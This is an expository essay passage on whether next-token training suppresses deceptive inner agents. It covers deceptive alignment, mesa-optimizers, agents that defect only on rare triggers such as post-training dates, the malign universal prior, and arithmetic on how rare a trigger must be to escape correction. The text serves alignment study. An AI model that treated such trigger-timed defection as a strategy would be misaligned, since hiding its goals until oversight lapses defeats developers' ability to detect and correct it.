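# Predictive loss as a constraint on inner agents, and departures confined to rare inputs

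## The argument and the terms it needs

Developers first train a large language model, which is a neural network, to predict text from books, websites and code. This stage is called pretraining. For each passage, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next, and training adjusts the network to give the actual next token a higher probability. In post-training, developers train the same network further, on examples or with rewards, until it works as an assistant or as an agent that carries out tasks.

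Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, have long worried that a network trained for one objective could come to contain an agent with a different one. A fairly natural reply for networks trained only to predict is that training scores the predictor on every token. An agent that used its outputs for anything besides prediction would predict worse, and training would tend to weaken whatever produced the bad predictions. An agent that lasts through training must therefore predict almost perfectly nearly all the time, and can act on its own goal only when the input is rare in the training data or absent from it.

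If that argument is right, it rules out an agent that constantly and heavily slants ordinary answers, but not one that predicts faithfully for a trillion tokens and then stops doing so.

### Log loss and the gradient update

The score is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the token that came next, measured in nats and averaged over tokens. Suppose a text runs "she put the kettle on the" and the next token is "stove". If the predictor gave "stove" a probability of 0.2, its loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61 nats. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69 nats, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. A predictor that is confident in a wrong token leaves little probability for the right one, so its loss is high. With only 0.01 on "stove", the loss is about 4.61 nats, and it grows without limit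 as the probability approaches zero.

Training changes a neural network through gradient updates, which Cohen and Hutter explain in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. The network is a program with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a small change in them makes a small change in the program. The training procedure feeds in a context from the historical record, works out how each parameter affects the resulting probabilities, and adjusts the parameters so that what actually happened next gets a higher probability.

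The network gives each candidate token a numerical score, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of "stove" is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of "stove". It is −0.8 when *p* is 0.2, −0.5 when *p* is 0.5, and almost zero when *p* is close to 1, so the loss has less effect on the parameters as the prediction improves. Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 requires raising the score of "stove" by ln 4, about 1.39, relative to the scores of the other tokens. A real training run would normally spread that increase over many updates.

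An update depends only on the current batch of text. If part of the network matters only for inputs outside the batch, the update can't correct that part's errors, though it may still disturb the part if its parameters also serve other functions. The loss depends only on the probabilities, regardless of the computation that produced them.

### Inner agents and simulated characters

An inner agent is a computation inside the predictor that chooses outputs to serve a goal of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the idea its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably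 keeps water in a bottle because its designer optimized it for that, but the cap does no optimizing itself. Gradient descent, the repeated application of gradient updates, is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings. When it produces a network that is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta"). The network's own objective is the mesa-objective, and the objective used in training is the base objective.

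They also warn that a mesa-optimizer, in their sense, is the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a small subagent inside an otherwise harmless network. The phrase "inner agent" makes this easy to forget. Cohen and Hutter do write of a "subagent", a subroutine that steers the rest, and "inner agent" covers both pictures. The difference matters because if the agent is a separable part, one can ask whether training would gradually remove it. That question is less clear if the same parameters do both the predicting and the scheming.

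*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) treats an inner agent as possible wherever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including on next-word prediction, because searching for a good answer can work better than memorising one for every situation. The agent's objective then has to agree with the training objective only on the training data. In a toy case from the 2019 paper, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in those mazes, and they lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

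An optimizer inside a predictor need not have a goal unrelated to prediction, though. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) expect any competent predictor to plan how to use its own resources. For example, a network forecasting tomorrow's posts on a web forum can't model the whole world, so it has to choose what to model. This planning doesn't conflict with training if all of it serves the next prediction, but small changes in the goal can create a conflict. One possibility they list is an agent that maximises predictive accuracy over the long run, which might accept a worse prediction now to make later text easier to predict.

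A simulated character is different again. Suppose the text is a spy novel and the next line belongs to a double agent. A good predictor has to work out what the double agent wants, which lie would serve him and how he would phrase it. It may well output a carefully planned lie, and the planning is part of the forecast. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish predicting what agents do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) make the distinction more concrete by asking which quantity in the world the network tracks and how its output follows from that quantity. A predictor tracks the process that generates its data and outputs what is most likely to appear there next. A deceptive agent might track the number of paperclips in the world and output whatever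 it expects to raise the count.

One transcript may not be enough to tell a simulated character from an inner agent, but the two affect the loss differently. The network lowers its loss when it correctly predicts a simulated spy's lie, and raises it when it tells a lie that serves its own goal in a text that would have continued differently. Training therefore puts pressure on inner agents that it doesn't put on simulated characters.

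### Deceptive alignment

The inner agent that worries people most has a model of the base objective and pursues that objective in training only so that training won't change its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment in the 2019 paper.

Their example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach the top left corner, A, in as few steps as possible. The robot's own objective is to reach the top right corner, B, in as many episodes as it can. There are five episodes, and parameter updates follow only the first two. Any wrong move in those two triggers an update that replaces the robot's objective with the base objective. If the robot heads straight for B in the first episode, it gets there only once, because the update makes it go to A from then on, whereas if it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its own objective and reaches B in the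 other three. A robot that fully understands the set-up therefore achieves more of its own objective by looking aligned until the updates stop.

They propose three conditions for this to occur.

- The agent's objective must extend across parameter updates. Otherwise it has no reason to care what an update does to its successors, and it simply defects at once.
- The agent must be able to model the fact that a selection process is at work, and what that process selects for. Without this it sees no reason to give up anything now.
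- The agent must expect the threat of modification to end some day, or waiting gains it nothing.

Hubinger and colleagues separate whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. In their account, while such an agent still mixes its own goal with the base objective, or mistimes its defections, training updates put some pressure on the goal but also select for better judgement about when to defect. Once the agent cooperates completely, its goal hardly affects its outputs, so updates have little to act on. The goal then stays essentially fixed, apart from random drift and any general pressure towards shorter or faster computation.

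All of this comes from reinforcement learning, where a system acts and training rewards the results of its actions. The grid task is an example, as is the most plausible source they offer for their first condition, a task in which actions have permanent consequences across episodes. In ordinary pretraining, by contrast, the text is fixed in advance, and the network's output on one passage has no influence on which passage comes next.

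Cohen and Hutter say that an argument by example supports a conclusion only about the kind of algorithm in the examples. Here the examples are of "model-free" reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns without an explicit model of its environment. They report that Hubinger takes the argument to cover any training regime, so they write out a version for imitation learners, which predict what a human would do next. A language model is an imitation learner if the action is writing the next word. In this version, the network contains a subagent that believes it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs in training change its parameters, and that its outputs in deployment will change the world. The subagent imitates faithfully until deployment. Cohen and Hutter reject this story, partly because they think gradient updates would degrade a subagent that contributes nothing to accuracy.

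### The argument in steps

A footnote in *Conditioning Predictive Models* comes close to the argument. If an agent's goal is something other than prediction, Hubinger and colleagues write there, it must either sacrifice some performance or predict well as a means of staying around in training. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Each gradient update changes the parameters so as to lower log loss on the inputs in the current batch.
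2. A departure is an output that the inner agent gives in place of the best available prediction, to serve its goal. Log loss is lowest, on average, for the best available prediction, so a departure raises the loss on the inputs where it occurs.
3. Updates therefore work against any computation that makes departures on inputs common in training. An inner agent that survives predicts almost perfectly on those inputs, whatever its goal may be.
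4. Its remaining departures fall on rare inputs, meaning inputs with very low or zero frequency in the training data, however common they may be in deployment.

Imagine a hypothetical agent that wants to promote a certain company. If it predicts praise for the company in every product review, it will often be wrong about the reviews in the training text, and each error will produce an update towards what reviewers really write. If it instead inserts the praise only in documents dated later than anything in the training data, the habit will never cause an error in training. The late date is then a trigger, meaning a feature of the input on which the departure depends.

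The first weakness in the reasoning is that training never reaches the lowest achievable loss. The remaining gap is the loss slack. A trained network makes many kinds of errors, and departures might be among them, perhaps even on inputs that aren't especially rare, if they add little enough to the loss. The larger the slack, the less strict "almost perfectly" in step 3 becomes. Bengio and colleagues face the same difficulty with a predictor of their own design, and answer that dangerous predictors are scarce at every level of loss.

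Step 3 relies on departures producing errors for updates to correct. An agent that never departs during training produces no such errors, so whether it persists depends on erosion, the loss through further training of computation that doesn't help on the training data. Strong erosion would make the argument's conclusion too cautious, since no idle agent would last until a rare input triggered it. But if erosion is weak, an agent could go unused for most of training and still work when its trigger appeared.

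"Rare" describes how often an input appears in the training data, but the danger lies in use, where the same input may be common. A date after the end of the training text never appears in training and turns up in every conversation a year later. Any such difference between the inputs in training and in use is called a distribution shift. Constant retraining doesn't remove the problem, as Hubinger argued in an interview on the podcast AXRP, because every new data point is a small deployment in which the model has to respond before it can be corrected.

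Log loss weights an error by how often it occurs and how much probability the right token lost, not by the damage the output does in the world. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of bad outputs does little harm, so developers can notice the problem and retrain. A guarantee that departures are rare is much less useful in a high-stakes setting, where a single output can be catastrophic. On AXRP, Hubinger described the real problem similarly, as actions so bad that no feedback mechanism can correct for them.

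Finally, a predictor can do harm without departing from prediction. If the most likely continuation of some text is the next move of a malicious AI, a good predictor outputs that move, which lowers its loss. The four steps don't apply to this case because it involves no inner agent.

People who accept most of the steps still disagree about how reassuring the argument is. Cohen and Hutter conclude that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. Bengio's group thinks a predictor trained to its specification would very probably be safe from hidden goals of its own, given assumptions that ordinary language models don't meet. The alignment theorist Paul Christiano is less reassured. In a scenario of his that Cohen and Hutter set out to rebut, a predictor matches all its past data and then makes a few well-timed "mistakes" that hand over control, though they note that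 he considers this possible rather than likely. Hubinger holds that good behaviour in training cannot reveal which goal produced it, yet his 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment from pretraining alone at only 1–5%, down from 5–10% at the start of 2024. His optimism rests mainly on the simplicity of the prediction goal, which makes training unlikely to favour an agent that has some other goal and only pretends to have this one.

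## What a departure costs an ideal predictor

The claim that a departure raises the loss has an exact form. Suppose that in some context the next token follows a set of probabilities *p*, one for each candidate, and that a faithful predictor outputs *p*. Its expected loss there is −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the candidates. That much comes from the uncertainty of the text itself, and no predictor can avoid it. A predictor that outputs different probabilities, *q*, has an expected loss of −Σ *p* ln *q*. Statisticians call the difference, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. An inner agent that departs only on a trigger pays the divergence only where the trigger appears, so over the whole text:

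average extra loss per token = frequency of the trigger × divergence on the trigger

If the agent cuts the probability of the true next token from 0.5 to 0.001, the loss on that token rises by ln 500, or about 6.2 nats. If the trigger occurs in one context in a billion and the suppressed token always comes next, the departures add about 6.2 billionths of a nat per token. This is an overestimate, because a faithful probability of 0.5 means that another token comes half the time. With only two candidates, and all the removed probability going to the other one, the divergence, which is the average increase in loss when the trigger occurs, is about 2.8 nats.

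A slight but constant bias raises the average loss far more. An agent that shifted every even choice between two tokens to 51–49 would add only 0.0002 nats of loss each time, but if every token were such a choice, the average loss would rise about thirty thousand times as much as it does from the rare departure.

Nobody could detect an increase of six billionths of a nat in a real network's average loss, because the network has far more loss slack than that. But for an ideal predictor, the running total matters, not the average. A trigger that occurs once in a billion contexts appears about a thousand times in a trillion tokens, and a thousand departures at 6.2 nats each add 6,200 nats to the total.

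### The odds against an agent hypothesis

The ideal predictor in most of this literature is a Bayesian mixture. It combines many hypotheses about where the text comes from, each with a prior weight, and its prediction is the weighted average of theirs. After each token, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the token, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

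An agent hypothesis gives the same predictions as the true hypothesis except when the agent inside it departs. While the two agree, the odds between them don't change. A departure like the one above, which assigns probability 0.001 to a token that the true hypothesis gave 0.5, divides the agent hypothesis's odds by 500.

How long the agent hypothesis survives depends on its starting odds. The usual prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, so an agent hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the truth would start with odds of 2^100 to 1 in its favour, or about 10^30 to 1. Each departure divides those odds by 500. After eleven departures they still favour the agent hypothesis by about 2.6 to 1, and after the twelfth they are about 190 to 1 against it. If the trigger comes once in a billion tokens, twelve departures take about twelve billion tokens.

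This penalty is severe by the standards of a training run, but it comes late. The agent hypothesis incurs no penalty while it predicts faithfully, however long it waits to depart. Its first departures then appear almost undiluted in the mixture's predictions, because the mixture still gives that hypothesis most of the weight.

### Mixtures and single hypotheses

The same calculation gives a general bound. If the truth has prior weight *w*, the mixture gives any text at least *w* times the probability that the truth gives it, because the truth is one of the terms in the mixture's average. Taking negative logarithms of both sides shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds the truth's by at most ln(1/*w*), however long the text is. For *w* = 2^−100, that bound is 69 nats, again enough for 11 departures at 6.2 nats each.

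A predictor that follows only its single most probable hypothesis does much worse than the mixture. Its errors can grow in proportion to 1/*w*, where *w* is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, instead of the logarithm of 1/*w*. Suppose there are a million hypotheses of equal weight, one of them true, each making definite predictions, and each false one errs just once, at a different time. Each error barely affects the mixture, because the other hypotheses outweigh the one in error. The single-hypothesis predictor may happen to follow each false hypothesis just before it errs, and so make 999,999 errors. For the mixture to make a large error, hypotheses with most of the weight must err together, and they then lose that weight. If each such error removes at least half of the remaining weight, a million hypotheses can produce only about twenty of them.

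### A learner that asks for help

Both bounds limit the number of errors but do not prevent the first one. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) try to prevent even that error by letting the learner query the demonstrator.

Their learner imitates a demonstrator, for instance a sales representative emailing a company's clients. Its actions affect what happens next, and nothing ever restarts, so a client who leaves is gone. Training and deployment therefore run together. The learner keeps a Bayesian posterior over models of the demonstrator, which it updates only on actions the demonstrator chose, and at each step it does the following:

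1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model gets in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designers choose α, and a smaller α lets in more models.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives.
3. If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, the learner hands the choice to the demonstrator.

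Suppose the top set holds the true model, which gives "reply" 0.9 and "delete" 0.1, and an agent hypothesis that has just departed and gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The learner takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.05 for "reply" and 0.1 for "delete", and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.85. The demonstrator deletes 10% of the time when asked, so the total probability of deletion is 0.185, compared with 0.95 under the agent hypothesis. While the true model is in the top set, no action's probability on a single step can be more than double what the true model gives it. Small increases can still compound over many steps, so the safety result also needs the questions to become rare.

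Cohen and colleagues prove that they do. With |A| available actions, and *w* now the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator, the expected sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is at most

*s* = |A| α^−3 (24/*w* + 12).

Because the sum is finite, the questions must thin out, though they may never stop. The true model stays in the top set for ever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, and as long as it does, the learner's own choices converge on the demonstrator's. The main theorem then concerns any bad event that would have had probability *p* over *t* steps with the demonstrator in charge. With the learner in charge, the probability that the event happens while the truth has stayed in the top set is at most about

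*t*²*s* / (ln(*t*²*s* / 27*p*))³,

leaving out a small correction to the logarithm. As *p* goes to zero, so does the bound. An inner agent can't make a disaster likely, then, if the demonstrator was unlikely enough to cause it.

However, "unlikely enough" here means extremely unlikely. The toy example has a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, about half a million candidate models of her, and α = 10^−14. In twenty runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client ever quit. With the same numbers and equal prior weights, *s* in the theorem is about 2 × 10^50, and the bound on a bad event falls below 1 only when *p* is smaller than about e^(−6 × 10^19). The guarantee holds in the limit but is uninformative at any probability a person would care about, although the learner itself seems to do well. When asked whether the learner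 could keep the risk of catastrophe within a small factor of the demonstrator's, Cohen replied that he thought so but hadn't proved it. He put 75% on the problem being in the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

The theorem also assumes realizability, which means that the true model of the demonstrator is among the learner's hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is infeasible in many real settings, since a computational model of a person will always be a little off. The environment must also respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and α has to be well below *w*, which the designers can only estimate.

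Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, showed how a poor choice of α can get the demonstrator killed. Take ten billion models of equal weight, and set α to one in ten thousand. The top set then has room for about ten thousand models, and since the learner breaks ties arbitrarily, the true model is almost certainly not one of them. All the false models predict correctly until the demonstrator is distracted, and then all predict the same action, which kills him. Because the predictions in the top set match, the learner takes that action without asking for help. After he dies, its requests for help return no action, which gradually eliminates every model that predicts he will act again. Holtman concluded that the learner would end up imitating a demonstrator who had always intended to get himself killed. If α is below one in ten billion, every model starts in the top set, including the true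 one. Its prediction differs from the others, so the learner asks for help and the attack fails. This fits the theorem, which guarantees nothing for Holtman's first choice of α because 1 − α/*w* is about minus a million.

### How many questions

Holtman made this point in the long discussion that followed *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Michael Cohen's online announcement of the result. Most of the discussion was about how many questions a safe learner would have to ask.

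Christiano opened with a hard case. There are N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On every decision, N − 1 hypotheses recommend an action and one warns against it. On nearly all the decisions, the warning is a false alarm from an agent hypothesis, but on one, it comes from the true hypothesis and all the others are attacking together. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. If the hypotheses start with equal weight *w*, it asks about 1/*w* questions, when one would hope for roughly the logarithm of 1/*w*.

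Cohen accepted this as a worst case and added that his own proven bound was even worse, but he found it "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world. If the learner's first observation is a paragraph of English, at least half of the hypotheses that started with more weight than the true one will have predicted a different paragraph. Ordinary data should therefore reduce the number of rivals exponentially fast, until those left can all predict well and err only on purpose. From then on, the number of questions depends on the ratio of the agent hypotheses' combined weight to the true hypothesis's weight, and Cohen thought a number proportional to that ratio was acceptable.

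Christiano argued that if a model of a person takes a trillion bits to write down, it would be no surprise for the honest version to need 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. Cohen replied that a single agent hypothesis takes only one question to expose, however much shorter it is. Christiano pointed out that a 100-bit difference also allows many such hypotheses, because the shorter program can be padded with useless bits in about 2^100 ways without becoming longer than the honest version. The same 100 bits that allowed one hypothesis 11 departures therefore allow about 10^30 hypotheses, and if each departs at a different moment, the learner needs a separate question for each.

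Cohen doubted that the agent hypotheses would wait for different moments to depart. Spreading the departures out exhausts the demonstrator's patience, which benefits agent hypotheses in general but not the one that departs first and gets caught. Each would rather wait for the moment when an error most advances its own goal, and if many choose the same moment, the learner can deal with them all by asking one question. Christiano answered that if a billion competent agent hypotheses face a learner that will ask at most a billion times, some attempt will succeed at an opportunity at least as good as the billionth best. Cohen objected that the learner asks whenever a hypothesis in the top set departs, rather than rationing its questions in advance, and that a competent agent would know this.

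Hubinger raised the possibility that agent hypotheses could cooperate by imitating the true hypothesis until it dropped out of the top set, then all departing from it at once. In a Bayesian mixture, however, imitating the true hypothesis doesn't increase their posterior weight relative to it, so with a small enough α it never drops out.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy offered a simpler algorithm that lets one count the learner's questions. In her sketch, every hypothesis makes a definite prediction, 0 or 1. She assumes that the truth has a prior weight of at least δ, discards every hypothesis below that, and assumes that the malign hypotheses together weigh at most ε. On each round, the learner adds up the weight behind 0 and behind 1, counting only hypotheses that have made no error yet. If one side leads by more than ε, or has no opposition, the learner outputs its answer. Otherwise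 the learner asks. A lead larger than ε is safe because the malign hypotheses weigh too little to create it.

The learner then asks about log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, it asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half the weight, and about log(1/ε) answers bring the weight down to around ε. At most about ε/δ hypotheses remain at that point, since none weighs less than δ, and each further answer removes at least one. If ε is one in a hundred and δ is one in a million, the first part takes about seven questions and the second about ten thousand.

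Christiano agreed that this settled the count for Bayesian predictors and demonstrators who don't act at random, and guessed that random behaviour would square the ratio ε/δ. But he worried about the size of the ratio, and thought there was a significant probability that it was 2^100 or more. He also expected efficient learning algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, not all of them. Hubinger similarly worried that gradient descent probably resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis, in which case the mixture's guarantees don't apply. One might train many networks and let the learner act only where they agree, but networks from the same training process tend to make the same mistakes. Cohen claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

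### Whether an agent hypothesis can be simpler than the truth

Much therefore depends on the relative length of two programs. Cohen thought the honest one should be shorter, because an agent hypothesis has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to depart from it. The part that computes what the demonstrator would do could be used as a hypothesis by itself, and it should be simpler than the whole.

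Christiano replied that part of a program's work can take more bits to write down than the program itself. A short program can generate a longer one and then run it, just as a compressed archive is smaller than the file it unpacks into. If the truth is a simulation of a human, and an agent can reason its way to that simulation from a more compact starting point, then the agent hypothesis is shorter. He added that if Cohen was right, there was nothing left to solve, because one could use the shortest hypothesis that fits the data. Cohen agreed, writing that he mainly expected this to be true and worked on the problem in case it wasn't.

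Abram Demski took up this question a few months later in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). He called it "exactly wrong" to think that anyone can show agents to be more complex than harmless hypotheses, since the lack of such a proof is the problem. A predictor of human text must already describe goals and planning, because the people who wrote the text have goals and make plans, so an agent hypothesis might not need a longer description to include them. And if a short piece of inserted code can turn any hypothesis into a treacherous variant, the variant is never much longer than the original. He argued that penalizing hypotheses for running time doesn't clearly help either, since an agent can spread a long computation over the whole time the system is in use.

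Neither side has a proof. Demski's code-insertion point seems the most useful to compare with the arithmetic above, because it concerns the size of the gap between harmless and treacherous hypotheses as well as which has more weight. If a harmless hypothesis needs only 20 bits of extra code to become treacherous, the treacherous variant starts with about a millionth of the harmless version's weight, so it will barely affect the predictions of a Bayesian mixture that contains both. Even so, Demski warned that a prior can be nearly optimal for prediction and still be unsafe to act on, since an adversary can place a few errors where they do the most damage.

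### Simulated beings in the universal prior

In 2016, Christiano gave a reason to expect a large head start. His reason applies to the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, which considers every possible program and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run a predictor that uses this prior, but theorists often treat it as the ideal.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay that develops Christiano's argument, points out that a very simple program may be enough to simulate a lawful universe in which intelligent life arises. To count as a hypothesis about a stream of data, the program must also specify an output channel, such as one cell of the simulated universe read at regular intervals. If the inhabitants identify the channel, they can take control of it and decide what the hypothesis predicts.

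In Cohen and Hutter's restatement of the argument, the inhabitants might have a motive to do so. They reason that someone in another universe may be using a predictor that simulates them. They broadcast a stream of observations from a world like the predictor's, chosen at random from many, and in some cases the stream matches the real data exactly. The predictor then gives their universe substantial weight as an explanation of its data. They can then insert a few well-timed errors, chosen to bring about an AI that takes control of the predictor's world and serves their interests. According to *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, they would pick their targets by sampling civilisations, finding the inputs to which those civilisations apply this kind of induction, and favouring the ones most worth corrupting.

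The rival hypothesis is plain physics, which has to specify the laws of our universe and then the place in it where the data come from, such as a particular camera. Specifying the place takes many bits. Christiano thought the beings might need fewer, because they aim only at places where predictions matter.

Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings must also guess the right camera, and their chance of doing so is as small as the number of bits suggests. If the beings aim at important places by drawing from some distribution over "important and exploitable" worlds, a program without beings could draw from the same distribution directly. That program should be shorter, and nothing would lead it to insert errors. Cohen and Hutter add that the beings would have to be willing to commit resources to a scheme whose success they could not check, and that if the explanation with beings were the simpler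 one, people ought to believe it about their own lives.

The strong part of this reply is the middle hypothesis, important worlds without the beings, but it works only if "important and exploitable" is easier to specify directly than through a simple universe whose inhabitants work it out. This is the same dispute as the one over the compressed archive. Kosoy granted in the 2021 exchange that a simulation hypothesis could explain very well why the predictor finds itself at a point suitable for attack, and so need many fewer bits to locate the data. She proposed a prior that lets every hypothesis use a large number of bits to locate its data without penalty, so that the beings would gain no advantage from locating it cleverly. Christiano was wary of trying to write down the right prior, because an attacker could exploit any flaw that remained.

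*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses a later objection, that the beings must understand the predictor well enough to control it while having less computing power than it takes to run it. The reply there is that such gaps are common, since almost any problem has both slow and fast algorithms. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* makes the case without the programs. In that version, any sufficiently clever oracle, a system built to answer questions, might conclude that it probably lives in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence oracles like it. The simulation would contain only the oracle and its observations, so it would take little computing power. The oracle might then answer accordingly.

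All this is very different from a network of fixed size trained on text, which has no room to simulate a universe. Christiano thought that agents would clearly beat honest physics in the limit of unlimited search. He thought they would probably do so in smaller models too, and wanted someone to study that case more seriously.

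## How much room an imperfect predictor leaves

Real networks fall well short of the ideal predictor. Researchers estimate how far short with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the final losses of many training runs. The best-known one splits the loss of a model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens, into three parts:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the irreducible loss, or floor, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If the formula is right, *E* reflects the uncertainty of the text itself. *A*/*N*^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the loss due to limited data.

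Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022, after training more than 400 models. Their published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28. They also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size part is 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34, or about 0.08 nats per token, and its data part is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or about 0.16. Chinchilla would be about 0.25 nats per token above the floor.

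That figure has not held up well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their refit put the floor at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original optimizer had stopped too early, because the DeepMind team averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula fit even worse. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes a fit to 217 of the smaller runs, which gives a floor of about 1.91. The same calculation for a model of Chinchilla's size then gives these results, in nats per token:

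| Fit | Floor | Due to model size | Due to data | Total above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, rounded values | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 2022, unrounded values | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 2024 refit | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 2026 refit | 1.91 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The last row extrapolates a long way. The 2026 fit uses only runs of less than 10^21 operations, and training Chinchilla took nearly 600 times that many, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

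The size part hardly changes from fit to fit, but the floor, *E*, rises as the data part falls. According to *Skaling* (2026), the runs in the middle of the range constrain *E* poorly, so the other coefficients shift to compensate. Its remedy is to fit the differences in loss between pairs of runs, where *E* cancels out, and recover *E* afterwards. This reduces most of the formula's extrapolation errors. The usual procedure, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes it, starts an optimizer from every point on a grid of 4,500 and keeps the result with the lowest error, so it returns one floor even where others would fit nearly as well.

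### Whether an agent can use the gap

Departures that each add 6.2 nats of loss, on one token in fifty, would raise the average loss by about 0.12 nats, which is the whole gap in the 2026 fit. Nobody suspects a network of departures that large and frequent, but the average loss alone couldn't rule them out. The 2022 and 2026 floors differ by about 0.2 nats, more than thirty million times what departures of the same size would add to the average loss if they occurred once in a billion tokens.

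This uncertainty only affects someone trying to detect an agent from the average loss. Gradient descent doesn't require an estimate of the floor. Suppose a single parameter *s* sets how strongly the agent departs when it meets its trigger. Contexts without the trigger contribute nothing to the slope of the average loss with respect to *s*, so that slope is the frequency of the trigger times the slope on the trigger, whether the network's loss elsewhere is 2 nats or 5. If some change to the parameters would reduce the departure and do no harm elsewhere, that change lowers the average loss, so a high loss alone doesn't protect an agent.

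Each occurrence also produces a strong training signal. When a departure cuts the probability of the actual next token to 0.001, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is −0.999, close to the largest possible magnitude of 1.

But an update uses only a sample of the text, so it contains noise from the rest of the batch. Suppose every ordinary token pushes *s* up or down at random, and tokens after the trigger push equally hard but always in the correcting direction. Over *T* tokens, the random pushes add up to about √*T*, and the correcting pushes add up to *T* times the trigger's frequency. For 1.4 trillion tokens, √*T* is about 1.2 million. A trigger that occurs once in a million tokens produces 1.4 million correcting pushes, just enough to stand out from the noise. One that occurs once in a billion produces 1,400, and the noise is more than 800 times larger.

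That is close to a worst case for correction, because it assumes that all text disturbs the parameter on which the departure depends. A network has billions of parameters, and some combinations of them may matter only when the trigger appears. Training on other text doesn't change those combinations, so even a single occurrence of the trigger can move the network toward correcting the departure.

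Memorisation suggests that networks do have such directions. Language models can recite some passages that appear only a handful of times in their training text, which would be impossible if noise always drowned out rare inputs. If ten exposures were enough to memorise a string, a trigger would have to occur less than once per 140 billion tokens to appear fewer than ten times in a training run as long as Chinchilla's, and it would have to be ten times rarer in a run ten times longer. Ten is only an illustration, since the number depends on the network and the string. "Too rare to correct" may therefore mean a few occurrences in the whole training text, a much stricter condition than one in a billion.

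A trigger differs somewhat from a memorised string, though, because a trigger such as a late date can appear in many different documents, while the string recurs in the same words. If all the departures depend on one internal switch, training on every occurrence adjusts that switch, and the comparison holds. Otherwise the network may memorise the right continuation of each document separately and still depart in the next one.

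A departure may also survive because removing it would make other predictions worse. Suppose the agent plans its departures with the same parameters that the network uses to forecast chess games and lawsuits. Removing the earlier one-in-a-billion departure would lower the average loss by 6.2 billionths of a nat per token. If the change also made the other forecasts worse by an average of 7 billionths of a nat per token, training would favour keeping the departure.

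Limited capacity can also count against the agent. The size term of the scaling law implies that one more parameter lowers the loss by roughly α*A*/*N*^(α+1), which all the fits in the table put at about 4 × 10^−13 nats per token for a model of Chinchilla's size. An agent with about 15,000 parameters to itself would therefore raise the loss through lost capacity by as much as those one-in-a-billion departures do. An agent with a million parameters would raise it by about 65 times as much. This assumes that training could use the freed parameters as well as new ones, which may not be true. An agent that shares nearly all its machinery with the predictor would raise the loss very little, and would also be the hardest to remove without damaging the predictor.

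### Dangerous predictors at a given loss

Bengio and colleagues approach the gap differently, by asking what share of predictors with a given loss are dangerous. With perfect training, their predictor would match its target exactly and so be as safe as the target. Their main theorem covers the imperfect predictors that training produces before reaching that point.

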